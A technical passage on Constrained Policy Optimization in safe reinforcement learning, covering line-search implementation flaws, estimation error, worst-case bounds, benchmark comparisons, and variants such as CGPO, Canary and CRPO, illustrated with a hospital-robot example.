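In Achiam and colleagues' pseudocode, the search enforces the limits themselves. Both libraries loosen this rule when the current policy already violates its limit. They accept a step if it does not raise the cost, and they drop the reward test so that a step can give up reward to reduce the cost. Suppose the hospital robot spends 9 seconds per run in restricted areas, its limit is 5, and the best available step would bring the cost down to 8. A literal check would reject the step and leave the robot at 9, but the libraries accept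 it. The looser rule also applies when the full step could have reached the limit. If the KL check shortens that step to 0.64 of its length, the new policy closes only about 64% of the gap and still passes. With several limits, the natural extension is to apply the rule to each cost separately, so that a violated cost may not rise while the others may rise as far as their limits.

Both libraries leave the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ out of the cost surrogate, so the cost test permits too large a rise. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a slack of 5, OmniSafe's test as documented would pass a step whose correctly scaled surrogate rises by as much as 500. The test therefore does little to stop a policy from crossing its limit. Once the policy is over the limit, the test works properly, because the permitted rise is zero and the missing factor makes no difference.

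By default, FSRL also divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation, which changes the units again. The test is about 5 times too lenient when that standard deviation is 0.05 and about 10 times too strict when it is 0.001, so the error can change from batch to batch.

A more serious problem is that FSRL keeps the last rejected candidate as the new policy when all ten tries fail. The code puts each candidate into the network before testing it and doesn't restore the old parameters after the tenth failure. All ten tries can easily fail because the code rescales every proposed step to length 1. If the KL cap corresponds to a step of length 0.05, for example, ten tries shorten the step only to 0.134, where the divergence is about seven times the cap.

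A longer search reduces the chance that every try fails. OmniSafe allows 200 tries for projection-based constrained policy optimisation, a relative of CPO. After about 75 tries, the scale is below one ten-millionth, roughly the precision of the 32-bit numbers that usually hold a network's parameters. A search that gets this far is in effect testing the old policy against itself, so the test passes.

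### What the check measures

The surrogates in the check are estimates, and several of their errors remain no matter how much the search shortens the proposed step.

The first problem is that CPO tests each step on the same batch it used to choose that step. Suppose the robot's latest batch has 200 runs, 50 of them by the short route, where the true rate is 0.08 collisions per run. That route should produce 4 collisions on average, but about one batch in twelve will contain at most one. With a single collision, the short route appears as safe as the long one, at 0.02 per run. The cost gradient then doesn't penalize the short route, and the proposed step increases its use. The check recomputes the collision cost from the same 50 runs, so it misses the error. Fresh runs with the new policy would reveal it, but they would also risk more collisions in the hospital.

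The estimate of the current cost is noisy too. If the limit is 0.05 collisions per run, a policy with a true rate of 0.065 exceeds it by 30%. Such a policy will average 13 collisions in 200 runs, but about one time in four it will have 10 or fewer, which is within the limit. Achiam and colleagues used similar numbers of episodes. One of their tasks for a four-legged robot had batches of 100,000 steps and episodes of up to 500 steps.

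The surrogate also assumes that the new policy visits each state as often as the old one does. In the side-door example from the previous section, the surrogate predicted 7.0 restricted seconds, but the true figure was 7.2. If the limit were 7.1, that policy would pass the check even with unlimited data.

Finally, errors in the value network affect the cost advantages. Achiam and colleagues estimate advantages from a blend of recorded costs and the network's predictions, controlled by a setting between 0 and 1. At 1, the estimate uses the recorded costs for the whole rest of the episode. With their more complex robots, that setting led to substantial overestimates of the cost gradient, and CPO took unsafe steps. The line search did not prevent them, presumably because it used the same advantages. Achiam and colleagues chose 0.5 after also trying 0.92 and 1, though 0.92 worked nearly as well.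 Overestimating a cost gradient makes CPO more cautious while the policy is under its limit, but if the policy is already over the limit, the same error makes a small correction look sufficient. Achiam and colleagues do not say whether this caused the unsafe steps.

### Errors over several limits

Suppose a step takes five costs slightly over their limits, and each check has a 5% chance of missing it. The search would then have to miss all five to accept the step, which is very unlikely. The more worrying case is a long series of steps, each of which might break any one of the limits. If each of the five checks has a 5% chance of giving a wrong answer, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

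$$1-0.95^5\approx0.23.$$

With three limits it is 14%. Some of the errors are false alarms, which only shorten the step. The others are missed violations. If the remaining checks pass, a single missed violation lets the line search accept a policy that breaks a limit.

All the costs are estimated from the same episodes, so a batch in which the corridors happened to be empty will understate both collisions and the energy spent on braking. If each of the five checks has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is between 5%, if the errors always occur together, and 25%, if no two ever do.

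Trying several scales gives a bad step more chances to pass, since the search stops at the first success. The added risk is smaller than it would be if the tries were independent, because neighbouring scales are checked on the same data and so share most of their errors. The new batch at each update adds more risk than the extra scales do. If 23% of updates have at least one wrong answer, a training run of 1,000 updates would have about 230 of them.

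The simplest correction for many tests, due to the statistician Carlo Bonferroni, is to divide the acceptable error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of missing any violation below 5% with five limits, the program allows each check a 1% chance. This works for any dependence between the errors. The program then has to turn the 1% into a margin below each limit. If the error of a cost estimate is roughly normal, with standard error $\sigma_i$, the check becomes

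$$\hat J_{C_i}(\theta_{\text{new}})+z\,\sigma_i\le d_i,$$

where $\hat J_{C_i}$ is the surrogate cost and $z$ depends on the permitted error. For one limit at 5%, $z$ is 1.64. For five limits it is 2.33 and for ten it is 2.58, so the margin grows slowly with the number of limits. Correcting for ten scales as well as five limits gives 3.09.

Rare events need large margins. Suppose each of the robot's 200 runs has either one collision or none. Without a margin, a limit of 0.05 permits 10 collisions in the batch. To keep the chance of approving a policy that exceeds the limit below 5%, the check can permit only 4, or only 3 with five limits and the Bonferroni correction. The robot would have to be much safer than its limit requires to pass reliably. With 2,000 runs, the corrected check could permit about 77 collisions, or 0.0385 per run, but each update would need ten times as much data. These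 margins allow only for sampling error in the collision count and don't correct a biased value network. The calculation also assumes that CPO did not use the same data to choose the step.

Achiam and colleagues build in a margin differently. They replace each cost $C_i$ with

$$C_i^+(s,a,s')=C_i(s,a,s')+\Delta_i(s,a,s'),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is never negative. In most of their experiments it is the probability, according to a small neural network, that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps: 5 for the simplest robot and 20 for the others. They retrain this network at every update. A robot that passes close to an unsafe area then incurs some cost even if it doesn't enter, so the estimate no longer depends entirely on a few rare entries. In their experiments this almost completely offset CPO's approximation errors. But the size of the margin depends on the learned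 network and a weight that the designer chooses (1 in most tasks and 0.01 in one), so it doesn't correspond to any particular chance of error.

### Costs over a fixed number of steps

A margin can't help much if the surrogate estimates the wrong quantity. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* that most benchmarks limit the undiscounted sum of costs over a fixed-length episode, while CPO and related methods estimate changes in a discounted sum over an infinite horizon.

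The plain and discounted totals can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new policy removes 3 restricted seconds at step 10 of the hospital robot's run but adds 4 at step 90. The plain total rises by 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the 3 seconds removed count for 2.71 and the 4 added count for 1.62, so the discounted total falls by 1.09. The change would therefore pass a check on the discounted cost even if the robot had no slack.

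Dai and colleagues instead estimate the new cost from the gradient of the plain sum:

$$\hat J_C(\theta+\Delta)=J_C(\theta)+\Delta^\top\nabla_\theta J_C(\theta).$$

The gradient comes from differentiating through the whole episode, which requires a simulator that supplies the derivative of each state with respect to the previous state and action. The gradient therefore includes the effect of each action on every later position and cost. For a step $\Delta$, the error in the linear estimate of the cost change is at most $\tfrac12\epsilon\|\Delta\|^2$, where $\epsilon$ measures how strongly the cost curves along the step.

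To compare this with the usual advantage-based estimate, they built a task in which an agent moves along a line for 100 steps and incurs a cost that depends on its position, with a limit of 8 on the total. They made updates of a fixed length, 0.01, and divided the error of each predicted change in cost by the size of the true change. A prediction with a relative error below 1 has the right sign, while an error above 1 is worse than predicting no change. At each of four stages of training, the advantage-based estimate's error, averaged over 100 repetitions, exceeded 1. The gradient-based estimate was far more accurate, though its errors were larger on a simulated running robot, whose dynamics are harder to differentiate.

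This matters most for a policy at or over its limit, because the libraries' tests then depend entirely on the sign of the predicted change. But the experiment doesn't show how often a line search would have approved a violating step, because Dai and colleagues measured the error of the estimate, not the outcome of an acceptance test.

They also built a training method, Constrained Gradient-based Policy Optimization (CGPO), around their estimate. It has no backtracking line search. With this estimate, the search would always accept the full step, because a linear estimate that meets the limit at both ends of a step also meets it everywhere between. CGPO controls the estimate's error by adjusting the size of the trust region, which it measures as plain distance in parameter space. After each update, it compares the predicted changes in reward and cost with the actual ones, so it detects a bad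 step only after taking it. If the reward prediction was poor, or the error in the cost was large compared with the distance to the limit, the next trust region is 0.8 times as large. If both predictions were good, it is 1.25 times as large.

Dai and colleagues tested CGPO on four simulated control tasks with one limit each, using five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of updates near the limit that violated it. APPO and SHAC-Lag both adjust a multiplier gradually, but SHAC-Lag uses gradients from the simulator.

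| Method | Cost estimate | Cart with pole | Robot arm | Two-legged runner | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGPO | gradient-based | 4.0 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| CPO | advantage-based | 6.0 | 30.7 | – | 24.6 |
| APPO | advantage-based | 6.6 | 46.0 | 18.3 | 9.5 |
| SHAC-Lag | gradient-based | 46.3 | 50.6 | 65.9 | 57.5 |

CPO has no percentage for the two-legged runner because it never found the best feasible policy on that task and made no updates near the limit. CGPO had the lowest percentage on every task and needed between a quarter and three-fifths as many simulated steps as CPO to converge.

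Dai and colleagues credit most of this to the better estimate, but other parts of the method seem to matter too, judging by the table. SHAC-Lag also uses gradient-based estimates, but about half or more of its updates near the limit violated it. APPO came fairly close to CGPO on the four-legged robot, even though it uses advantage-based estimates. CGPO also adapts its trust region, which CPO does not, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the estimate.

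The need for derivatives is a serious restriction for a real robot. Without them, a program can estimate the gradient of the plain sum by weighting each recorded action by the total cost of its episode. Dai and colleagues tried this on 100-step episodes and found average relative errors between 36 and 202, depending on update size, compared with 0.001 to 0.04 for the simulator's gradients. This method is particularly noisy, so the result is little evidence about advantage-based estimates. For systems without usable derivatives, Dai and colleagues suggest training a neural network to predict the next state, reward and cost, and differentiating through that network. On two such tasks this improved performance while keeping the cost within its limit, but it needed extra computation, and any error in the learned model carries over into the cost estimate.

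Discounting can be avoided without a differentiable simulator. The exact formula relating two policies also has a version for plain sums over a fixed number of steps, with advantages that depend on how many steps remain. A designer could train the cost's value network with the step number as an input, as Dai and colleagues do for CGPO, and use the resulting advantages in CPO's surrogate. The line search would then check the quantity that the limit applies to, although errors from sampling and from changes in the states visited would remain.

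## What an accepted step guarantees, and what has been measured

Suppose the line search has perfect data, so that every surrogate it checks is exact. An accepted step can still break a limit, because the surrogate assumes that the new policy visits each state as often as the old one. Achiam and colleagues prove how far over the limit the true cost can go. If the new policy $\pi_{k+1}$ solves the trust-region problem exactly, each of its costs satisfies

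$$J_{C_i}(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d_i+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_i}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the limit, $\delta$ the cap on the average KL divergence and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The remaining symbol is

$$\epsilon_i=\max_s\Big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\big[A^{\pi_k}_{C_i}(s,a)\big]\Big|.$$

$\epsilon_i$ is found by averaging the old policy's cost advantages over the new policy's actions in each state, then taking the largest average in absolute value. In the side-door example, the old policy crosses the ward half the time, so a robot that has just entered can expect 20 more restricted seconds. The new policy crosses 60% of the time, which raises this to 24. The average advantage in that state is therefore 4, and so is $\epsilon_i$.

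### Where the bound comes from

The surrogate and the exact formula average the same advantages but weight the states differently. Their difference is therefore the change in how often the robot visits each state, multiplied by the average advantage there. In the side-door example, 5% more runs enter the ward, and 0.05 × 4 gives the surrogate's error of 0.2 seconds. For the worst case, Achiam and colleagues assume that every state has the largest advantage:

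$$\text{error}\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_i}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big|d^{\pi_{k+1}}(s)-d^{\pi_k}(s)\big|.$$

State frequencies change only because the policy chooses different actions. Achiam and colleagues measure the change in actions by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. They prove that the sum above is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of this distance. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is needed because one different action can change the robot's path for the rest of the episode.

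By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, so its average is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Multiplying the three factors gives the bound.

Pinsker's inequality is nearly tight here. When the share of short-route runs rises from 25% to 30%, the total variation distance is 0.05 and the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.057. Most of the looseness comes from the other two steps, which assume that each changed action diverts the robot permanently and that it always ends up in the worst states.

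With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_i$. If a cost is at most 1 per step, its discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon_i$ reaches 0.07. To reduce the factor to 1, a designer would have to make $\delta$ about two million times smaller. A program also can't measure $\epsilon_i$ from a batch, since the maximum includes states the robot has never visited.

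The form of the bound is more useful than its size. It adds the permitted excess to the limit rather than to the old policy's cost, so the excess doesn't build up from one update to the next. It also applies to all the limits at once, each with its own $\epsilon_i$, and adding a limit doesn't weaken the bound on the others.

The bound also holds after the line search. The proof requires only that the new policy's surrogate costs are within their limits and that its average KL divergence is at most $\delta$. Any shortened step that meets both conditions exactly has the same guarantee, and its actual divergence can replace $\delta$ in the bound. In the earlier three-parameter example, the search accepted a step with a scale of 0.64 and a divergence of 0.20 instead of 0.50, which reduces the factor in front of $\epsilon_i$ by about a third.

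A matching bound limits how far the reward can fall in one update. Its proof compares the new policy with the option of keeping the old one, so the old policy must already meet every limit.

### Three versions of the update

The provably safe update that Achiam and colleagues set aside in favour of a fixed trust region subtracts the worst-case error in advance. For each cost it requires

$$\hat J_{C_i}(\pi)+\beta_i\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)}\;\le\; d_i,$$

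where $\hat J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is the surrogate cost of the new policy $\pi$. The update also penalizes divergence in the objective. With a large enough $\beta_i$, every policy in training meets every limit, provided that the first one does, and the reward never falls. The bound above implies $\beta_i=\sqrt2\,\gamma\epsilon_i/(1-\gamma)^2$, or about 14,000 times $\epsilon_i$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Suppose a designer sets $\epsilon_i$ to 0.1 and the current policy has 5 units of slack. Even a step that leaves the surrogate cost unchanged could then have a KL divergence of only about 0.000013, nearly 800 times less than the usual 0.01.

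CPO's trust-region update has no such penalties, so it keeps each limit only to within the worst-case bound.

The implemented version has neither guarantee, because even its final check relies on estimates. Experiments are needed to show how well it stays within its safety limits.

### The first experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on five combinations of robot and task, each with a single limit, so these tests don't show how CPO handles several limits at once.

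In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for running quickly around a large circle, with a radius of 15 for a simple point robot and 10 for a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. It incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip that extends 2.5 or 3 units to either side of the centre. The limit on the total cost was 5 for the point robot and 10 for the other two. In the Gather task, the point robot and the ant earn 10 for each apple they collect and incur a cost of 1 for each bomb. The limits were tight, at 0.1 bombs per episode for the point robot and 0.2 for the ant.

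CPO roughly enforced the limit in all five experiments, and did so more steadily than the primal-dual method. In the two experiments with the point robot, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit. TRPO, which ignores costs, broke the limits, so staying within them required the robots to give up some reward.

Cost shaping adds a predicted probability of entering an unsafe state to the cost. In four of the five experiments, the main comparison plots this shaped cost rather than the true cost, because the algorithm limited the shaped cost. The true cost is never higher than the shaped one, so those policies had a margin that the plots don't show. But in a separate test that measured the true cost, CPO came close to meeting its limit even without shaping.

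Achiam and colleagues also replaced the limit with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 per unit of cost. On the ant's Circle task, policies trained with a penalty of 1 earned high rewards but incurred enormous cost, while those trained with a penalty of 5 avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward. Any useful penalty lies in the narrow range between 1 and 5, and CPO found a suitable trade-off without a search over penalties.

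The worst-case bound is too loose to explain these good results. With the experiments' $\gamma=0.995$, it allows a cost to exceed its limit by up to about 5,600 times $\epsilon_i$. In the Circle tasks, the unshaped cost can't exceed a discounted total of 200, so for a limit of 10 the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon_i$ passes 0.034. The costs stayed near their limits because the surrogates happened to be accurate enough on these tasks, and they might not be on harder ones.

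### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) compared CPO with other methods in Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019. A point robot, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo each had to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes among hazards. Each pairing of robot and task had two levels of difficulty, for 18 environments in total, and the layout changed at random in every episode.

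The environments contain several kinds of hazard, but Ray and colleagues combined them into one cost, which was 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction. They set a limit of 25 on its undiscounted total over an episode of 1,000 steps. Like the 2017 experiments, theirs provide no direct evidence about enforcing several limits at once.

The comparison included two *Lagrangian* methods, which adjust a stored multiplier gradually, as the primal-dual method does. One uses TRPO's updates and the other uses those of PPO, a popular method without cost limits. The table shows each result divided by plain PPO's. "Violation" is the amount by which the final average cost exceeds the limit, so 0 means the policy met the limit and 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did.

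| Method | Return, all 18 | Violation, all 18 | Violation, point | Violation, car | Violation, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.07 |

CPO earned more reward than the Lagrangian methods, but it failed to meet the limit in almost every environment. With Doggo, it exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did, even though PPO ignores the limit. The Lagrangian methods kept their costs close to the limit throughout the benchmark, but with Doggo they earned almost no reward (0.00 and 0.05 of PPO's return), and a robot could match that result by standing still. On the point robot, which is a fairer test, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.57 of PPO's return with almost no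 violation.

Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, who was also an author of the 2017 paper, acknowledge that this contradicts the 2017 findings. They attribute the violations to approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new environments are harder than the old ones. Two differences in their set-up could also have hurt CPO. They left out cost shaping, which had absorbed most of CPO's errors in 2017, and they used batches of 30,000 steps for the point robot and the car, so each update relied on only 30 episodes, compared with 200 for the ant in 2017. They tuned each class of algorithm by hand, used three random seeds per environment, and warn that their results may not show each method at its best.

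Results also depend on the implementation. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, compares implementations of the same algorithms by their ratio of average reward to average cost. CPO scored 0.56 in SafePO, Safety-Gymnasium's own library, 0.27 in Safety Starter Agents, the code OpenAI published with Safety Gym, and 0.17 in a third library. TRPO-Lagrangian varied much less, from 0.40 to 0.51, so CPO scored higher than it in SafePO and lower in the other two libraries. The ratio doesn't show whether a policy met its limit, and SafePO's developers had a reason to tune their own code well. Still, CPO's score varied threefold between implementations, so it is hard to attribute the poor results of 2019 to the algorithm alone.

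The Lagrangian methods don't always stay within their limits either. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that on two of the easier Safety Gym tasks, both CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit during training and kept exceeding it after their policies had settled.

Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describes how the Safety Gym benchmark exposed the limits of CPO and led to *PID Lagrangian* methods, which borrow a standard device from control engineering. An ordinary Lagrangian method responds only to the accumulated violation, while a PID method also responds to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing, which damps the swings. The thesis adds that Safety Gym can test whether a learning procedure works but can't establish that a system is safe to deploy, because its hazards are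 crude stand-ins for real ones.

### CPO in newer comparisons

Recent tests in *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) show a different failure. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong compared their method with CPO and ten others on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, using the SafePO code for the existing methods. They set the cost limit to zero because they considered no amount of catastrophic failure acceptable. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian at the end of training, over five seeds.

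| Task | CPO reward | CPO cost | TRPO-Lagrangian reward | TRPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, push | −1.6 | 5.8 | −0.65 | 9.3 |
| Point, button | −3.2 | 5.8 | −0.72 | 15 |
| Point, goal | −1.5 | 9.3 | 0.11 | 17 |
| Car, push | −1.4 | 4.2 | −0.21 | 6.3 |
| Car, circle | 0.96 | 0.98 | 13 | 18 |
| Car, goal | −0.89 | 13 | 0.29 | 16 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 880 | 0.0 | 160 | 2.1 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | −3.8 | 0.016 | 21 | 6.3 |

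CPO had the lower average cost on every task, the reverse of the result from 2019. Depending on the task, between 76% and 100% of its episodes had no violation. But its reward was negative on six of the eight tasks, which can happen when a robot moves away from its goal, and it combined a high reward with zero cost only on the hopper task. Tetteh and Fleming also found that CPO got very little reward on the one task where it stayed within its limit of 25.

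The change in the limit from 25 to zero probably accounts for much of this. A policy can't have slack under a limit of zero, and Kanwar and colleagues find signs that CPO spent much of its training on recovery steps, which ignore reward. But the code and several settings also differ from those of 2019, so the two comparisons can't isolate the effect of the limit. Despite its caution, CPO averaged up to 13 units of cost per episode when the limit was zero.

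### Limiting how often an episode goes over

Since a limit on an average still permits some very costly episodes, Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, adapt CPO to limit the probability of such an episode. If $C$ is the total cost of one episode, their method, which they call Canary, aims for

$$P(C>d)\le p,$$

where $d$ is now a limit on a single episode and $p$ is the acceptable share of episodes that exceed it.

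CPO can already handle this in principle if the designer gives each episode a cost of 1 when it exceeds $d$ and 0 otherwise, and limits the average to $p$. But such episodes are rare. With $p=0.02$ and 200 episodes per batch, a policy at its limit produces about four of them, and the whole estimate depends on those four. A common alternative is to limit the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share $p$ of episodes, but that estimate also depends on only about four episodes.

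Canary uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost instead, which it estimates from every episode. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

$$P(C-\mu\ge\lambda)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda^2}\quad\text{for any }\lambda>0.$$

Setting $\lambda=d-\mu$ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most $p$ gives Canary's constraint,

$$\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(d-\mu)^2,\qquad \mu\le d.$$

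For $p=0.02$, the mean must lie at least seven standard deviations below the limit, since $\sqrt{1/0.02-1}=7$. If costs followed a normal distribution, about two would be enough.

The hospital robot shows how strict this is. Its best mixed policy spends 20 restricted seconds in a quarter of runs and none in the rest, so the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 8.7. With $p=0.02$, Canary's constraint would reject this policy for any limit below about 66 seconds, even though no run spends more than 20.

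To use CPO's surrogates, Canary has to write the squared total cost as a sum over steps. It tracks the cost so far, $y$, and gives each step with cost $c$ a second cost of $c^2+2yc$ (ignoring discounting). An episode with costs of 1 and then 2 has second costs of 1 and 8, which add up to 9, the square of the original total cost of 3. The policy's input must include $y$ because the second cost of an action depends on it.

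The result is a CPO problem with two constraints, one on the mean and one from Cantelli's inequality. Canary solves it in closed form and then runs a backtracking line search. The update takes one of three forms, depending on what the trust region allows:

- If some step meets both constraints, Canary chooses the one with the highest predicted reward.
- If it can meet only the constraint on the mean, it reduces the violation of the Cantelli constraint as far as possible while keeping the mean within its limit.
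- If it can't bring the mean within the limit, it ignores everything else and lowers the mean.

The condition on the mean has to come first because the Cantelli constraint contains $(d-\mu)^2$, which is also large when the mean $\mu$ is far *above* the limit $d$. Without that condition, a policy that consistently exceeds the limit by a wide margin would pass.

Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case bound to the first form of update. The extended bound contains the same factor, $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, plus terms that grow as $p$ shrinks, and it also leaves out estimation error. It limits the violation of the Cantelli constraint but not the probability of a costly episode, which none of the three updates guarantees to keep below $p$. Their experiments also used undiscounted costs, and the bound doesn't apply to those results because the factor grows without limit as the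 discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Canary was tested on three simulated tasks with $p=0.02$ and 30 seeds: an ant with a limited battery, a point robot that must reach a goal among hazards, and a small grid of ice. CPO used the 0-or-1 cost, while CVaR-CPO, a trust-region method, and CPPO, a Lagrangian method, both limit the conditional value at risk. The table gives the share of episodes over the limit and the average reward in the second half of training.

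| Method | Ant: over limit | Ant: reward | Point: over limit | Point: reward | Ice: over limit | Ice: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |
| CPO | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
| CPPO | 4.8% | 48 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 1.00 |
| PPO | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.00 |

Canary was the only method with an average violation rate below 2% on all three tasks. It met the target in all 30 training runs with the ant and in 87% of runs on each of the other tasks. CPO met it in none of the runs on the first two tasks and in 7% on the third. CPO removed most of PPO's violations, but consistently settled at 1.5 to 3 times the permitted rate. With the point robot, CVaR-CPO also met the target in 87% of runs, and its average reward was higher than Canary's, though the difference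 is within the noise.

Much of Canary's success comes from the margin in Cantelli's inequality. In every run with the ant and the point robot, Canary settled on a policy that violated its own constraint. The constraint requires the mean to be 7 standard deviations below the limit, but the typical policy kept it only about 6.1 below with the ant and 5.0 with the point robot. That was still enough to keep costly episodes under 2%. The margin reduces reward, as the ant's results show, but a smaller one based on a normal distribution would be dangerous. With the ant, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would underestimate the share of costly episodes by a factor of about two million.

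Canary's estimates are more reliable than the alternatives when the share of episodes with any cost is larger than $p$, and the advantage grows with that share. The advantage is largest for battery use, since every run uses energy, and smaller for collisions. If a robot collides in 5% of its runs, Canary learns from those 5%, while with $p=0.02$ the other two constraints depend on about 2% of runs.

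Tangri and Calliess limit one kind of cost at a time. With three costs, the same construction would give six constraints, and the designer would have to decide which mean to restore first when no policy in the trust region satisfies all six. Also, if each cost may exceed its limit in 2% of episodes, as many as 6% of episodes could exceed at least one limit.

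## When no step meets every limit

CPO's ordinary update works only if some step inside the trust region meets every limit, and sometimes none does. With a single limit, this is easy to check. A step inside the trust region can lower the linearised cost by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\,b^\top H^{-1}b}$, so if the current violation $c$ is larger than that, CPO needs a different kind of update.

A policy that breaks a limit doesn't always need a recovery step. In the three-parameter example, the reward gradient is $(3,2,1)$, steps have length at most 1, and the first cost rises with $x$. If the policy is over the first limit by 0.5, CPO can lower $x$ by 0.5 and use the rest of the step to raise $y$ and $z$. The new policy meets the limit, and the predicted reward still rises by 0.44.

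In other cases feasible policies exist but are too far away to reach in one update. Suppose the hospital robot starts by taking the short route in 90% of its runs and averages 18 restricted seconds per run, against a limit of 5. To meet the limit, it has to take the short route in only 25% of runs. With a cap of 0.01 on the KL divergence at the fork, that takes ten or eleven updates, and the robot breaks the limit throughout.

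The limits may also be impossible to meet together. If the hospital cuts the energy limit from 200 to 190 watt-hours, the robot must take the short route in at least a third of its runs, but the limit on restricted seconds allows it in at most a quarter. A stricter measure of safety can have the same effect with the limits unchanged. Kim and colleagues' trust-region method for several limits, SDAC (safe distributional actor-critic), limits the mean of a cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The multiple depends on a chosen risk level and is 1.27 at a level of 0.25. If this measure were applied to restricted seconds at that level, the limit of 5 would allow the short route in only about 3% of runs, but the original energy limit requires it in at least one run in six.

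When the trust region contains no acceptable step, it is impossible to tell from a single update whether the feasible set is empty or just too far away.

### The recovery step for one limit

CPO responds by dropping the reward and lowering the violated cost as far as the trust region allows:

$$\min_\Delta\; b^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

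This is a TRPO step that minimizes the cost instead of maximizing the reward. In the example, a policy that is 1.2 over the first limit would take the step $(-1,0,0)$, which reduces the violation to 0.2 and lowers the predicted reward by 3. The next step can be an ordinary update.

Ignoring reward during recovery can have lasting effects. Kanwar and colleagues construct a small example that can be pictured as a robot choosing whether to enter a ward and, once inside, choosing between a safe passage and a dangerous short cut. The best policy always enters and takes the safe passage, which earns the full reward at no cost. But a recovery step can also lower the cost by making the robot enter less often, and entering more often never lowers it. If the robot initially enters half the time, CPO can never earn more than half of the best possible reward. The example depends on a cost limit of zero.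 Under a positive limit, recovery would end once the cost was low enough, and the ordinary update could then make the robot enter more often.

### Costs that pull against each other

With several limits, CPO also has to decide which cost to lower. Suppose a policy has two parameters, steps again have a length of at most 1, and the cost gradients are

$$b_1=(1,0),\qquad b_2=(-0.8,\,0.6).$$

The angle between the two cost gradients is about 143 degrees, so they largely oppose each other. The policy is over its first limit by 1 and over its second by 0.1. A recovery step on the first cost alone is $(-1,0)$. It removes the first violation but raises the second cost by 0.8, which increases the second violation from 0.1 to 0.9. Similarly, a hospital robot that always takes the long way round to avoid collisions uses more energy.

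In this example, a single step can lower either cost by 1, which is enough to meet that cost's limit. Meeting both limits takes a step of length 1.8, which is longer than the trust region allows. Checking the limits one at a time therefore does not show whether the trust region contains a step that meets them all.

If the line search rejects every step that raises a violated cost, the policy will never move, because the step $(-1,0)$ raises the second cost however short it is. A program that recovers one cost at a time must therefore test only the cost it is currently lowering.

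### Lowering one cost at a time

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) turns this into a complete training method. In each round the program estimates every cost. If none exceeds its limit by more than a tolerance $\eta$, it takes one ordinary step towards higher reward and ignores the costs. Otherwise it picks any cost that does and takes one step to lower it. The method needs no multipliers and no feasible starting policy, and any standard method such as TRPO can compute the steps.

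When limits conflict, each CRPO step that lowers one violation can raise the other. In the two-parameter example, with full-length steps, no tolerance and the larger violation always chosen, the violations go from $(1, 0.1)$ to $(0, 0.9)$, then to $(0.8, -0.1)$ and $(-0.2, 0.7)$. Each pair of steps lowers both costs by only 0.2, so the policy needs ten steps to meet both limits. A program that switches back to CPO's ordinary update as soon as the trust region contains a feasible step could switch after three steps.

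Xu and colleagues nevertheless prove that the method converges. When it uses natural policy gradients, which are essentially TRPO's steps with a different rule for their length, the shortfall in reward and the violation both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ updates. Reducing the violation to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many updates. The primal-dual method they compare it with has a proven rate of $1/T^{1/4}$ for the violation when it approximates the value functions, so the same reduction would take 10,000 times as many updates.

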